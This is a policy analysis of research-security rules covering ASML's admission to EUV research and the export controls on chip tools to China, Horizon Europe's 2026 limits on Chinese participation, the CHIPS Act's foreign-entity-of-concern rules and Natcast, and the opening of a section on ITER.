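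### The purchase of Silicon Valley Group

The plan for two competing licensees lasted less than two years. In October 2000 ASML offered to buy SVG, which VerWey calls the last American supplier of lithography tools. Intel had concluded that it could not rely on SVG to deliver an EUV machine, and it lobbied for the sale.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, opened a 45-day investigation in March 2001. Its main concern was an SVG subsidiary, Tinsley Laboratories, which polished mirrors for EUV research and spy satellites. On 3 May, after the case had reached the presidential decision stage, the committee cleared the purchase. Under the terms in ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001), ASML had six months to seek alternatives for Tinsley, including by trying in good faith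 to sell it. If it found no buyer, it could keep Tinsley but had to run it under restrictions.

ASML kept this promise. In December 2001 it sold Tinsley to SSG Precision Optronics, a Massachusetts maker of space optics. Semiconductor Digest's *ASML sells Tinsley to SSG Precision Optronics* put Tinsley's annual sales at about $12 million, compared with $1.2 billion for the whole SVG deal, and reported that Tinsley's chip-lithography work would transfer to ASML. The review protected a small defence business but let the rest of the American lithography industry pass into foreign ownership. That was consistent with a narrow view of security as stopping leaks of military technology, but hard to reconcile with the concern for American toolmakers that had kept Nikon out.

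The condition on Tinsley was also easier to enforce than the 1999 conditions because it covered one asset, set a deadline measured in months, and specified what would happen if no buyer appeared.

### Leverage over sales to China

After Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, ASML was the only company left building EUV machines. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed it to sell one to a Chinese customer. The United States could have required its own licence if American parts had made up more than a quarter of the machine's value, but the Commerce Department's audit found that they made up less. The audit contradicts VerWey's argument that the 55 per cent condition guaranteed enough American content for US export controls to apply.

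American officials had to persuade the Dutch instead. They pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member states coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. According to Evertiq's *Dutch cancel ASML chip-equipment sale to China*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government in at least four meetings, and US officials shared an intelligence report with Prime Minister Mark Rutte during his visit to Washington. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

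In 2023 Washington gave itself a stronger legal tool by changing its own rules. It began to require licences for sending two older ASML models to advanced Chinese chip plants, however little American content the machines had, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. The Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement in September 2024, and ASML said it would now apply to The Hague rather than Washington, according to a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*. For a rule like Washington's to apply, a machine needs only some American parts. ASML had acquired a major source of them in 2013, when it bought Cymer, a San Diego company that makes light sources.

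The controls have kept EUV machines out of Chinese chip plants but have not stopped China from making advanced chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes Chinese firms using older deep ultraviolet machines to make them, though in much smaller quantities than the US-led industry. China is also building its own EUV machine. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine*, citing Reuters, says that former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. Restrictions on selling machines had not prevented these engineers from changing employers. The prototype had produced no working chips by that December, and the government's target for producing them was 2028. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expected commercial use no earlier than 2030.

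### Foresight and luck

The chipmakers wanted a new generation of machines by about 2002. EUV LLC produced a working prototype in 2001, but products with EUV-made chips went on sale only in 2019. Engineers met the need in the meantime by improving deep ultraviolet machines. ASML's admission probably helped EUV prevail over rival methods, since ASML dropped a competing electron-beam project in 2001. But admission was far from sufficient for EUV's success, as ASML still needed $6 billion in commitments from Intel, Samsung and TSMC in 2012. VerWey finds that government policy had little or no effect on EUV's progress after about 2006. Samsung and TSMC were the first to use the machines in production, and Intel, which had funded the early work, followed only in 2023.

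Congress had wanted the policy to protect American toolmakers, and it failed to do so, although US companies still supply important parts. *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in an American start-up developing a different EUV light source. The policy did reduce dependence on Japan. Japanese firms now have about 10 per cent of the lithography market and ASML roughly 90. But chipmakers that had refused to rely on one supplier now have only one for EUV. The former head of EUV LLC partly blames the ban on licensing Japanese firms for this lack of competition. Nikon's long commitment to electron-beam lithography and the rising cost of EUV were probably at least as important, since Japan had its own government-backed EUV programme and Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003,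 partly to keep it competing in EUV.

In 1998, Borrus foresaw that ASML could break the Japanese hold on the market and that SVG might suffer. He noted that the Dutch were close allies, which mattered because the technology had military uses, and predicted that Chinese companies would one day seek access to American research, as Japanese companies did then. He did not predict that the Dutch would gain a monopoly or that it would be used to keep machines from China. VerWey finds that the officials who set the terms of ASML's admission were responding to political pressure over taxpayers' money and had no explicit plan to protect the technology.

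Choosing a firm from an allied country made later cooperation more likely, so the leverage was not pure luck. But it did not depend on keeping Nikon out. Japan was also an ally, and in 2023 it agreed with the Netherlands and the United States to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, a deal analysed in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. If Nikon had succeeded instead of ASML, the United States might have had much the same influence over the Japanese government that it now has over the Dutch.

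## Horizon Europe and its limits on third countries

The US government negotiated ASML's admission with one company, whereas the European Union sets general rules for Horizon Europe, its research programme of about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027. By default, organisations anywhere in the world can take part, but since 2026 the rules have excluded Chinese organisations from most of the programme's technology research, including most work on AI.

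### Who may join and who receives money

Article 22(1) of Regulation 2021/695, as amended, lets any organisation join a project if it meets the conditions in the regulation and in the call for proposals (European Union, 2025). A typical consortium needs three independent organisations in different countries, one in a member state and the other two in member states or associated countries. It can then add partners from anywhere.

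An associated country is a third country (one outside the EU) that has agreed to pay into the programme, such as Norway, Israel, Canada or the UK. Its organisations can receive EU money and take part on the same terms as those from member states unless a call sets limits, according to the European Commission's *List of Participating Countries in Horizon Europe* (2026). Association can cover only part of the programme. South Korea joined the part on global challenges and industrial competitiveness in 2025, and Japan was completing a similar agreement for 2026, according to the *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* by UKRO, the UK research sector's office in Brussels.

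Organisations in other third countries normally pay their own costs. The European Commission can fund one that it considers essential to a project, and organisations from a list of poorer countries qualify for funding without that finding. The list is in the Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 15. General Annexes*, which sets the standard conditions for most calls. It omits China but includes Iran and North Korea, although sanctions can still rule out particular organisations there.

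A Chinese university would therefore normally have joined as an associated partner, which works on the project without signing the grant agreement or claiming costs. Excluding such a partner saves the EU very little money, and the project loses a contribution that someone else was funding.

### The powers in Article 22(5) and 22(6)

Article 22(5) contains two separate powers. The first applies to projects "related to Union strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". For these, a call may admit only organisations in member states, or in member states and other named countries. The Commission must connect the project's subject to one of those four grounds, but it need not show that any particular country is dangerous. "Autonomy" also covers avoiding dependence on foreign suppliers, so the power extends well beyond military secrets. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have some extra protection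 because any limit on them must respect the agreement that brings them into the EU's single market.

The second power, an ownership and control test, lets the Commission exclude a firm located in the EU or an associated country if a non-associated country, or an organisation from one, controls it directly or indirectly. The Commission can do so only in individual calls, for "duly justified and exceptional reasons", and to protect the strategic interests of the Union and its members. It can also admit a foreign-controlled firm on conditions.

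Article 22(6), which does not mention security, is easier to use. It allows extra eligibility criteria, including an organisation's location, where these are "appropriate and duly justified" in view of "specific policy requirements" or the project's nature and objectives.

The Commission exercises all of these powers through work programmes, which usually cover two years of calls. It adopts them after putting drafts to a committee of member states, so the EU can add or remove an exclusion without new legislation. In the United States, Congress wrote the category of foreign entity of concern into a statute.

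In EU funding law, control generally means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a firm, directly or through other companies. A majority shareholder usually has control, and a smaller shareholder with a veto over strategy may have it too. The European Commission's General Annexes set no percentage for Chinese control and refer applicants to separate guidance. For Russia they apply a simpler test from EU sanctions law, which excludes firms outside Russia if Russian bodies own more than 50 per cent of them. A percentage is easier to check, but an owner can get around it by selling a few shares.

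### The 2021 dispute over quantum and space

The first serious dispute over Article 22(5) was about friendly countries. In early 2021 the Commission drafted a work programme that would have kept the UK, Switzerland and Israel out of calls on quantum technology and space, although all three expected to pay into the programme as associated countries. The Commission wanted Europe to develop these technologies without relying on outsiders. Universities and several member states objected that the three countries were among Europe's strongest research partners, so leaving them out would weaken the projects the policy was supposed to protect.

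The Commission compromised but kept the power to decide which non-EU countries could take part. It adopted the first work programme on 15 June 2021 (European Commission, *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2021-2022 6. Civil Security for Society*, 2021) and then prepared a revised version. Research Professional News' *Non-EU countries’ promises around sensitive technology projects are under consideration* reported that the revision would settle which non-EU countries could join 21 calls on space and quantum technology, and that the Commission was weighing promises from countries that wanted to join. Outside governments could now act to gain admission, much as ASML had.

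Other disputes then delayed association for two of the three countries. The UK became an associated country only in 2024, after a long argument about trade rules for Northern Ireland, and Switzerland only in 2025, after a wider disagreement about its treaties with the EU. So for several years these disputes were a bigger obstacle for both countries than the quantum and space limits.

All three countries are now associated, and the UK takes part in everything except one investment fund. The European Research Council's *List of restricted topics in the HE main 2026-2027 WP* (2026) shows how the Commission currently uses the first power in Article 22(5). Its AI entries include a project on the security, privacy and robustness of AI models and another on artificial general intelligence for healthcare. Both admit organisations from every associated country but exclude American and Chinese ones,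 because neither the United States nor China is associated. Association still does not guarantee access to every call, and the Commission could propose the 2021 limits again in a later work programme.

### What the 2026-2027 rules close to Chinese organisations

The EU sorts its projects, which it calls actions, by type. Innovation actions produce designs, prototypes, pilots and other work close to the market. Research and innovation actions, called research actions below, aim to produce new knowledge or test whether a new technology is feasible. Coordination and support actions mostly exclude research and cover activities such as bringing researchers together.

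The EU closed innovation actions to Chinese organisations in 2023 and most research actions in 2026, according to Science|Business' *Here’s how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026). However, The Next Web (2026) writes that Chinese bodies can still contribute as associated partners, and Corvinus University's *Key changes in the Horizon Europe 2026-2027 Work Programme* says the general limit on research actions covers firms under Chinese control as well as organisations in China.

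The General Annexes support Science|Business's account. A Chinese organisation cannot take part "in any capacity" in a closed research or innovation action, even as an unpaid associated partner, a subcontractor or an outsider who contributes data or equipment. The Next Web's account is therefore right only for the fields that remain open. The Corvinus summary overstates the restrictions on research actions, because the specific rule on Chinese-controlled firms covers only innovation actions.

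| Organisation | Innovation actions | Research actions | Coordination and support actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most universities and firms in China | Closed | Closed outside listed fields | Open to unpaid partners unless the call excludes them |
| Universities under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Firms in Europe under Chinese control | Closed in critical technologies where the call says so | Open unless the call sets a limit | Open unless the call sets a limit |

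The open fields for research actions are mostly social or environmental. They include democracy, cultural heritage, climate science, biodiversity, food, pollution and rural life, along with the EU's "missions" on climate adaptation, oceans and soil. The list omits health, civil security, and the part of the programme that covers digital technology, industry and space. Within energy and transport, only climate science is listed. This version of the annexes appears to be a draft amendment from May 2026, but its list closely matches UKRO's summary of the adopted programme. The main difference is an added field on a "nature-positive economy", which fits the new biodiversity calls described in Euresearch's *Horizon Europe 2026–27 Work Programmes*.

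The Commission can grant case-by-case exceptions to the limits on research and innovation actions "for justified reasons", but the annexes do not define those reasons. They provide no exception for universities under the industry ministry, which are banned from every type of action in the main work programme. These universities include Beihang University in Beijing, one of a group known as the Seven Sons of National Defence.

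A Chinese company's subsidiary in Europe can join a research action on AI that is closed to Peking University, unless the call restricts foreign control. It cannot join an innovation action in any of ten critical technology areas, which include AI, semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics, if the call applies the control test. Treating the subsidiary more leniently than the university is odd if the main danger is that knowledge will reach China, because the subsidiary's owner there can ask for it.

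A separate rule closes part of this gap. In projects that the Commission marks as sensitive for European communication networks, "high-risk suppliers" and any firms they own or control cannot be beneficiaries, affiliated entities or associated partners, even in research actions. The Commission has labelled Huawei and ZTE, China's two big makers of network equipment, high-risk suppliers. The assessment covers a supplier's ownership and governance, its links to a foreign government and the laws of its home country.

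Unlike the US rules on deemed exports, these limits don't depend on a researcher's nationality. They let a Chinese citizen employed by a Dutch university work on a project.

### An AI project with a Chinese partner

Suppose universities in Leuven, Bologna and Zurich want to develop tests of whether AI systems used in laboratories report their own mistakes. They also want to include a university in Hangzhou that has built a large collection of such mistakes and would pay its own costs. They might apply to the €90 million funding call for trustworthy AI in science described in ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025).

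The consortium is valid without the Chinese university because Belgium and Italy are member states and Switzerland is an associated country. The universities apply under the topic HORIZON-RAISE-2026-01-01, which is a research action (European Commission, 2026). The Hangzhou university cannot join because AI in science is not among the open fields. It also cannot become an unpaid associated partner, act as a subcontractor, or supply its collection as a contribution in kind.

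The three European universities can ask for an exception, perhaps by arguing that nobody else has comparable data. Without published criteria, they cannot easily tell whether the argument would succeed, so designing the project around an exception would be risky.

They could also change the project to test AI systems that interpret satellite images of forests. One of the open fields covers environmental observation and digital solutions for environmental policy. If they found a suitable research call there with no further limits, the Hangzhou university could take part as an associated partner. Much of the method might stay the same. Eligibility therefore depends on which part of the programme funds the research, which is only a rough guide to how sensitive the research is.

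A coordination and support action would be another possibility. It could bring European and Chinese researchers together to compare test methods, with the Hangzhou university as an unpaid partner. It could not normally fund research, so it is more relevant to partial cooperation on AI safety than to a joint laboratory. The call would also have to let the university take part, and it may not. The healthcare topic mentioned above is a coordination and support action, but it admits only organisations from the EU, the European Economic Area and associated countries.

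If the partner were Beihang instead of the university in Hangzhou, changing the project would not help. The Europeans could still publish their tests for Beihang's researchers to read.

### The Commission's reasons and its critics

The Commission gives two reasons for the limits on organisations in China. The first is reciprocity. The EU and China had agreed to work on a joint roadmap for cooperation in science and innovation, but the Commission complains of a "persistent lack of progress" on fair conditions. The second is the "undesired transfer" of intellectual property, which it says is supported by Chinese laws and industrial policies such as civil-military fusion, the data security law and the Made in China 2025 strategy.

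The reciprocity argument supports the ban on innovation actions better than the newer ban on research. The European Commission writes that the roadmap talks have made progress mainly on conditions for research and have lagged on those for innovation. If reciprocity were the only concern, this would be a reason to keep research more open. The research ban therefore depends mostly on the argument about leaks, which is plausible for unpublished know-how but weaker for results that the project will publish anyway.

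The Commission based the country-wide limits on Article 22(6), probably because Article 22(5) would have required it to link every affected project to a strategic interest, which would have been difficult for innovation actions on every subject. It used Article 22(5) to restrict firms in Europe under Chinese control, citing dependence, leakage and foreign interference. The regulation reserves that power for exceptional reasons and individual calls, but the Commission now intends to use it for innovation actions across ten technology areas. This makes the exception fairly broad, although each call must still state the restriction.

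The rule on universities under the industry ministry has a clearer security basis. The Commission points out that Horizon Europe funds only civil applications, whereas civil-military fusion is meant to move knowledge into China's armed forces. The rule depends on the partner's institutional ties and applies even to harmless subjects, so a historian at Beihang cannot join a cultural heritage project through the university.

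CEIAS's *The EU realpolitik turn in research cooperation with China* (2025), an analysis from a Central European think tank, describes the draft rules as part of the "securitization" of research, in which governments come to treat knowledge mainly as a security matter. A commentary in Caixin Global's *EU Shuts China Out of Science Projects* (2026) argues that shutting China out will harm Europe. It notes that European companies spend only 1.2 per cent of GDP on research and development, and that the EU has 109 of the world's 1,453 "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion. It argues that Europe's main weakness is turning research into products, and that Europe is giving up access to a country strong in AI and 6G.

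These figures can support either side. If Europe is slow to commercialise its own research, it may need capable partners, but it also has more to lose when a partner commercialises the research first. The commentary's case is strongest in fields where Chinese groups are ahead and would bring more knowledge than they took away. NEC's exclusion from SEMATECH raised the same issue of shutting out a partner with knowledge to offer. The European rules make no general allowance for such partners, although the Commission could admit them through its case-by-case exceptions.

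Nobody seems to have published a count of Chinese participants before and after the 2026 change. The new limits apply to the 2026-2027 work programme, which is worth €14 billion. Science|Business reported in November 2025 that the Commission planned to remove China from half of a €93.5 billion programme, but that sum covers seven years.

Official spending data would not settle the matter either. The regulation requires the Commission to report how much money goes to organisations in third countries, but most Chinese partners would have received none, so the totals would leave most of them out. Many projects from the 2026 calls have also barely begun, because the Commission has up to eight months after a deadline to sign grants.

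### The Council's text for 2028 to 2034

The next programme would put more of these limits into the main regulation. The Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), the version that went to ministers in June 2026, keeps the principle that any organisation in the world may take part, and it does not name China. But it adds an article on research security, which it defines as managing the risks of critical knowledge being transferred, foreign influence on research, and research being used to suppress rights or undermine EU values.

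Under Article 21a, a work programme could set eligibility restrictions that are "appropriate and duly justified", much as Article 22(6) allows now. For exceptional reasons, it could also require a participant's owners, controllers and executive management to be based in member states or other eligible countries. The current regulation does not mention management. Under the new test, a European firm with European shareholders might fail because of where its executives are based. The text also makes restrictions on high-risk suppliers compulsory, whereas the current regulation leaves them to the Commission's work programmes.

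Participants would also have to take proportionate security measures throughout the project, and applicants might have to supply a security self-assessment and an initial plan for managing the risks. The Commission could reject or stop a project that did not comply. It already has this power under the present security rules, but those deal largely with classified information. A companion text from the Council of the European Union, also titled *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), leaves the work programmes to specify which projects need special security rules. Ministers agreed their position on that text on 26 June.

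Horizon Europe now funds only civil applications, but its successor could also support dual-use research, which has both civil and military applications. That could make these limits more common, because some results would have military value from the start and the Commission would have a stronger reason to check who takes part. But the Commission could no longer argue that the military ties of the industry ministry's universities conflict with a purely civil programme, which is one of its present arguments against them.

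The text is also meant to settle in advance disputes like the one in 2021. Association agreements could exclude a country from parts of the programme after an analysis of the security risks and the benefits. European Economic Area members and candidates for EU membership would be exempt, but the UK, Switzerland and Israel would not. They would at least learn of such an exclusion while negotiating what they pay, although work programmes could still add other exclusions later.

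A distant country could associate only if it had a good scientific base, an open market economy, respect for human rights and democratic institutions. China could hardly qualify, so its organisations would still depend on what each work programme allowed. The regulation would apply from January 2028, but the European Parliament still has to agree to it, and ministers have not yet settled the budget or the "EU preference" provisions that Article 21a draws on.

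## Foreign-entity rules in the research programmes of the US CHIPS Act

The main US limit on Chinese participation in chip research is Congress's bar on "foreign entities of concern", a category it defined in January 2021 in a statute that the CHIPS and Science Act amended the following year. The 2022 Act provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing and $11 billion for research, according to *Introducing NSTC Membership* (2024), a presentation by Natcast, the non-profit that then ran the Act's main research consortium. Foreign entities of concern can receive none of this money. A separate and harsher rule, the technology clawback, also requires companies that take manufacturing subsidies to limit their own research with these entities.

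### What makes an entity "of concern"

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these programmes, set out the full definition in September 2023. Under NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a foreign entity is of concern if it meets any one of seven conditions:

- The State Department has designated it a terrorist organisation.
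- It is on the Treasury's main sanctions list, or bodies on that list hold at least 50 per cent of its votes.
- The government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea owns it, controls it, or has jurisdiction over it or directs it.
- The Attorney General has alleged that it was involved in activities that led to a conviction under certain laws, including those on espionage, theft of trade secrets, arms exports and computer crime.
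- It is on the Entity List.
- It is on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, or bodies on that list hold at least 50 per cent of its votes.
- The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, has found that its unauthorised conduct harms US national security or foreign policy.

Congress set five of these conditions, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America* (2021). NIST added the Entity List, the list of military-industrial companies and both 50 per cent tests.

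The condition about the four governments covers the most organisations, because "jurisdiction" includes any organisation registered in one of the four countries or with its principal place of business there. A private Chinese company with no state shareholder is therefore an entity of concern, and so is an American chipmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai. An AI safety coalition that adopted this definition would have to exclude every developer based in China, whatever research the developer offered to share.

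Citizens, nationals and residents of the four countries fall under the definition only while they are in one of those countries. NIST added this limit after companies complained that its draft could stop them from sharing technology with Chinese citizens anywhere in the world. Nationality alone therefore does not make a Chinese engineer working lawfully in the United States or South Korea an entity of concern.

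A firm registered in an allied country can still fall under the definition because of its owners. The threshold is 25 per cent of the firm's votes, board seats or equity, held directly or indirectly by one of the four governments, by people or organisations under their jurisdiction, or by any combination of these. Vesterbrug Optics, an invented example, has its headquarters and laboratory in Eindhoven. Its Dutch founders own 74 per cent, an investment company in Shanghai owns 15 per cent, and a Chinese engineer living in Suzhou owns 11 per cent. Neither Chinese shareholder reaches the threshold alone, but together they hold 26 per cent, which makes Vesterbrug a foreign entity of concern.

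If the engineer moved to Eindhoven, her shares would stop counting and Vesterbrug would no longer meet the definition. If the founders then gave the Shanghai investor two of the company's seven board seats, Vesterbrug would meet the definition again. The investor would probably not have decisive influence under the EU's test in either case, so the American threshold can exclude a firm that its Chinese shareholders do not control.

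Some companies asked NIST to use only published lists, which they could check. Another commenter warned that China could easily set up small research bodies faster than officials could list them. NIST replied that Congress had set the criteria and that companies could investigate their partners. Applying criteria beyond the lists makes evasion harder, but companies must find out for themselves whether, for example, an engineer in Suzhou owns part of a Dutch supplier.

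### Two sets of rules

The same definition has different consequences for manufacturing subsidies and research awards. A company that receives both has to follow both sets of rules.

| | Technology clawback | Research programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of manufacturing subsidies | Participants in funded research |
| What is barred | Joint research and licensing with entities of concern on listed technologies | Funding or including entities of concern, or giving them non-public results |
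| What is allowed | Standards work, research within a corporate group, some outsourcing and customer support | Most other business with entities of concern |
| Who enforces it | The Commerce Secretary | NIST's CHIPS research office |
| Penalty | Loss of the full award | Set by the terms of each agreement |

The technology clawback applies throughout the award and covers research that a company funds with its own money. The company may not knowingly do joint research with an entity of concern, or license trade secrets or know-how to one, if the work relates to a technology that raises national security concerns. NIST's list of such technologies includes chips for quantum computers, radiation-hardened chips, compound semiconductors such as silicon carbide, and electronics already under export control for national security or regional stability reasons.

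NIST deliberately made the clawback broader than export controls, partly because recipients may have laboratories abroad that those controls do not reach. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the rule says there will be no exemptions or special licences and that the limits may be stricter than those in an export licence. Joint research already under way when NIST published its list in September 2023 can continue if the company records it in its funding agreement, but the Commerce Secretary can still require the company to end it as a condition of the subsidy.

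The Secretary can open a review based on information from anyone. The company then has three business days to answer questions, unless it gets more time, and 14 days to challenge an initial finding against it. If the finding stands, the Secretary must recover the whole award, however small the joint project was. Companies asked to be able to negotiate a lesser remedy, but NIST replied that Congress had given it no discretion.

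Companies have some protection because they must act "knowingly" to break the rule, though a company that deliberately avoids learning who its partner is still counts as acting knowingly. A severe penalty may deter violations, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid lawful projects with partners whose ownership they cannot establish.

### The dispute over "joint research"

NIST published a draft of the rule in March 2023 and received 27 submissions, many of them from chip companies and trade associations. They argued that its definition of "joint research" was so broad that it would disrupt ordinary business with little benefit to security. For example, Chinese companies belong to the international bodies that set technical standards, so a broad ban could have kept American firms out of discussions of those standards.

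NIST kept a broad definition of joint research, which covers any research and development that two or more parties do together, but added five exceptions. They allow work on standards, research within a corporate group, and warranty or customer support. Companies can also agree specifications for a product that one will sell to another, and do the engineering needed to have existing products made, packaged or tested elsewhere. In explaining this last exception, NIST mentions only packaging, assembly and testing, but the rule itself also includes foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies.

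The draft rule had also applied the clawback to a recipient's affiliates, which Congress had not mentioned. NIST removed affiliates from the clawback but was concerned that a parent company could put the subsidy in one subsidiary and do the forbidden research in another. The final rule therefore lets the Secretary recover up to the full award if a related company does such research. Because the Secretary can choose a lesser remedy in that case, a company could lose less money if its parent carried out a project than if it did so itself.

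NIST refused other requests for exemptions. It would not exempt tests of chemicals and materials on particular chipmaking machines, or most technical work with customers on fitting chips into their products. It also refused an exception for published information and fundamental research, both of which BIS exempts from export controls. NIST argued that a joint project could start from public knowledge and still produce advances that benefit the foreign partner.

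This argument is weaker for theory than for laboratory work. NIST's definition of research and development includes "theoretical analysis", so a subsidised chipmaker could risk its entire award by co-writing an openly published paper on quantum chip design with a Chinese university. The companies won most of the exceptions they needed for everyday business, but not an exception for open science.

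### Rules for funded research

The limits on research awards mostly apply to the funded project rather than the company. The statute bars foreign entities of concern from receiving the money. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), which sets out its policy on international partners, also bars them from taking part, so a Chinese university could not join even at its own expense.

Recipients may still do business with entities of concern and have subsidiaries in China, but they may not give either of them non-public results from the funded research. In one respect this is stricter than the clawback, under which a subsidised manufacturer can do joint research with its own Shanghai subsidiary, subject to export controls. A company with a research award cannot send a subsidiary in China the raw data from the project.

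NIST set no limits on the citizenship of a recipient's employees, but it could require security reviews of everyone working on a project. Recipients could accept foreign money and generally did not have to report conversations with foreign partners. Like the EU's rules, these rules make it easier for individual Chinese scientists to take part than for Chinese institutions.

Partners from allied countries could join a project with or without funding, but a US organisation had to lead it. NIST considered whether the foreign partner was essential, for instance because it had facilities or expertise not readily available in the United States. It also assessed the protection of data and intellectual property, the effect on plans for US production, and the partner's willingness to undergo a security review. The policy also barred partners based in a country of concern, so a Chinese laboratory could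 not be admitted even if it had a unique machine that would give a Dutch laboratory a strong case.

### Membership of the National Semiconductor Technology Center

Congress required the Commerce Department to set up the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a public-private consortium for chip research. Natcast, a non-profit created in 2023 to operate the center, opened membership in September 2024. Companies, universities and laboratories working on chips could become core members, while investors, training bodies and others could join as affiliates with fewer benefits.

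According to Natcast's *Driving Collaboration and Innovation*, every member had to maintain a "meaningful" US presence. Foreign entities of concern and countries of concern were ineligible. Members did not have to be American-owned, so a company from Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands could join through a real operation in the United States. SEMATECH had refused NEC despite its US plant, but NEC could have qualified under Natcast's rules. Vesterbrug could not have joined, even with a laboratory in Texas, unless it first reduced its Chinese shareholding.

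Core members could apply for research grants and were eligible for the board that advised on the research agenda. From 2026 they were also due to license the consortium's intellectual property and work in shared facilities. Allied firms could therefore have learned from the consortium's work and influenced what it studied.

Natcast planned to let the organisations doing the research keep ownership of their inventions, while sharing general findings and data with members. NIST also banned the consortium from giving non-public results to entities of concern or to subsidiaries in China. A Korean chipmaker with a laboratory in California and a factory in China could have joined, but would have had to keep those results from staff at the factory. This would have been hard to enforce because engineers in the same company share knowledge informally. NIST relied on security plans, personnel reviews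 and training, and reserved the right to impose extra limits on the consortium's operator.

### The removal of Natcast

Natcast had little time to put these arrangements into practice. On 25 August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Natcast's chief executive that the Biden administration had created the organisation illegally. Lutnick (2025) said the Commerce Department therefore rejected an agreement giving Natcast up to $7.4 billion, which officials had signed in that administration's final week. The department announced that NIST would take over the consortium.

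Lutnick argued that officials had set up a corporation to act as a government agency without the specific authority they needed from Congress. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the Justice Department supported him, although it had informally advised the previous administration that the plan was lawful. Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists and objected to terms that restricted later administrations. None of these complaints concerned foreign members.

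The department cancelled funding for three planned research facilities, including an EUV centre in Albany, New York, on which it and Natcast had expected to spend up to $825 million. Former officials told Zhang that the money would now go to short-term product development instead of a lasting institution. One expected that many companies would not engage again after spending years on plans the government dropped. Another pointed out that nearly every major chip company already took part in imec, a Belgian research centre that partly inspired Natcast.

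### Research awards since 2025

NIST replaced Natcast's plans with a general call for proposals, open until September 2029, for projects of at least $10 million. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025) requires applicants to be registered in the United States and to have their principal place of business there, meaning the place from which their officers direct the company. Foreign partners can receive money only through a US applicant's project, and they have lost the advisory role that NSTC membership offered.

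The announcement excludes "foreign adversaries", which include every foreign entity of concern and any other organisation whose actions, policies or personnel decisions such an entity controls. This control test has no percentage threshold. If Vesterbrug's engineer moved to Eindhoven, the company would pass the 25 per cent test, but NIST could still exclude it if the Shanghai investor controlled whom it hired. A foreign adversary also cannot count as a domestic applicant, so Tarnbrook Photonics, the invented Oregon company with a Shenzhen owner, is ineligible despite its American registration and factory.

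Applicants must explain how their inventions could lead to production in the United States, and NIST's terms must keep the resulting intellectual property under domestic control. NIST judges proposals on a single criterion that combines economic and national security, so a foreign partner's place in a project may depend on protecting American industry as well as preventing leaks. The announcement sets no fixed penalty for breaking the security terms. NIST negotiates each agreement separately, so the consequences can vary between recipients.

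NIST was still inviting proposals in 2026 as it began to make large awards. The biggest included $500 million for SandboxAQ, which uses AI to develop materials (Jamison, 2026, *SandboxAQ Wins $500M CHIPS Award for Semiconductor R&D*). In September the department completed awards of up to $775 million in total to the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and four quantum computing companies (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*).

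Some of this money has gone to companies with strong foreign connections. In November, the Department of Commerce agreed to give up to $38 million to Diraq Holdings Inc., a quantum computing company with a research base in Australia and several US sites (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026). Diraq must spend the money on manufacturing, testing and research facilities in the United States (商傳媒, *Diraq獲美晶片法案3800萬美元研發補助 成唯一入選矽自旋量子業者*, 2026). The quantum company D-Wave said in May that its proposed award would help expand research sites in Canada, Florida and Connecticut (D-Wave, 2026). If the final agreement kept that plan, the programme is also paying for research in an allied country.

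The department has taken shares in return for the quantum awards. *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026) uses company filings to show that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each gave it shares worth their full $100 million award at signing, although about half of the cash depends on milestones. Holding back cash gives the department leverage that the Energy Department lacked once ASML had the EUV technology. That leverage will help enforce the foreign-entity rules only if the agreements let officials withhold payment when a company breaks them. The milestones probably measure technical progress rather than compliance.

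## ITER, a fusion project that kept rival states as members

The CHIPS Act bars Chinese universities from joining research projects it funds, even at their own expense. Yet the United States and China have been partners since 2003 in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Russia has also remained a member throughout its war against Ukraine. Few research consortia have kept so many rivals together for so long. ITER is years late and far over its original budget, partly because of an arrangement that makes its members hard to replace.

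### From the Geneva summit to seven members

ITER's members want to learn whether fusion can work at the scale of a power station. Fusion joins light atoms into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. ITER will fuse deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen that the European Commission's *Fusion energy and ITER* describes as the most promising fuel. The reactor is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets keep a very hot gas, or plasma, away from the walls. Its designers intend it to release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. It will not generate electricity, and the 50 megawatts exclude the power used by the magnets and the rest of the site.

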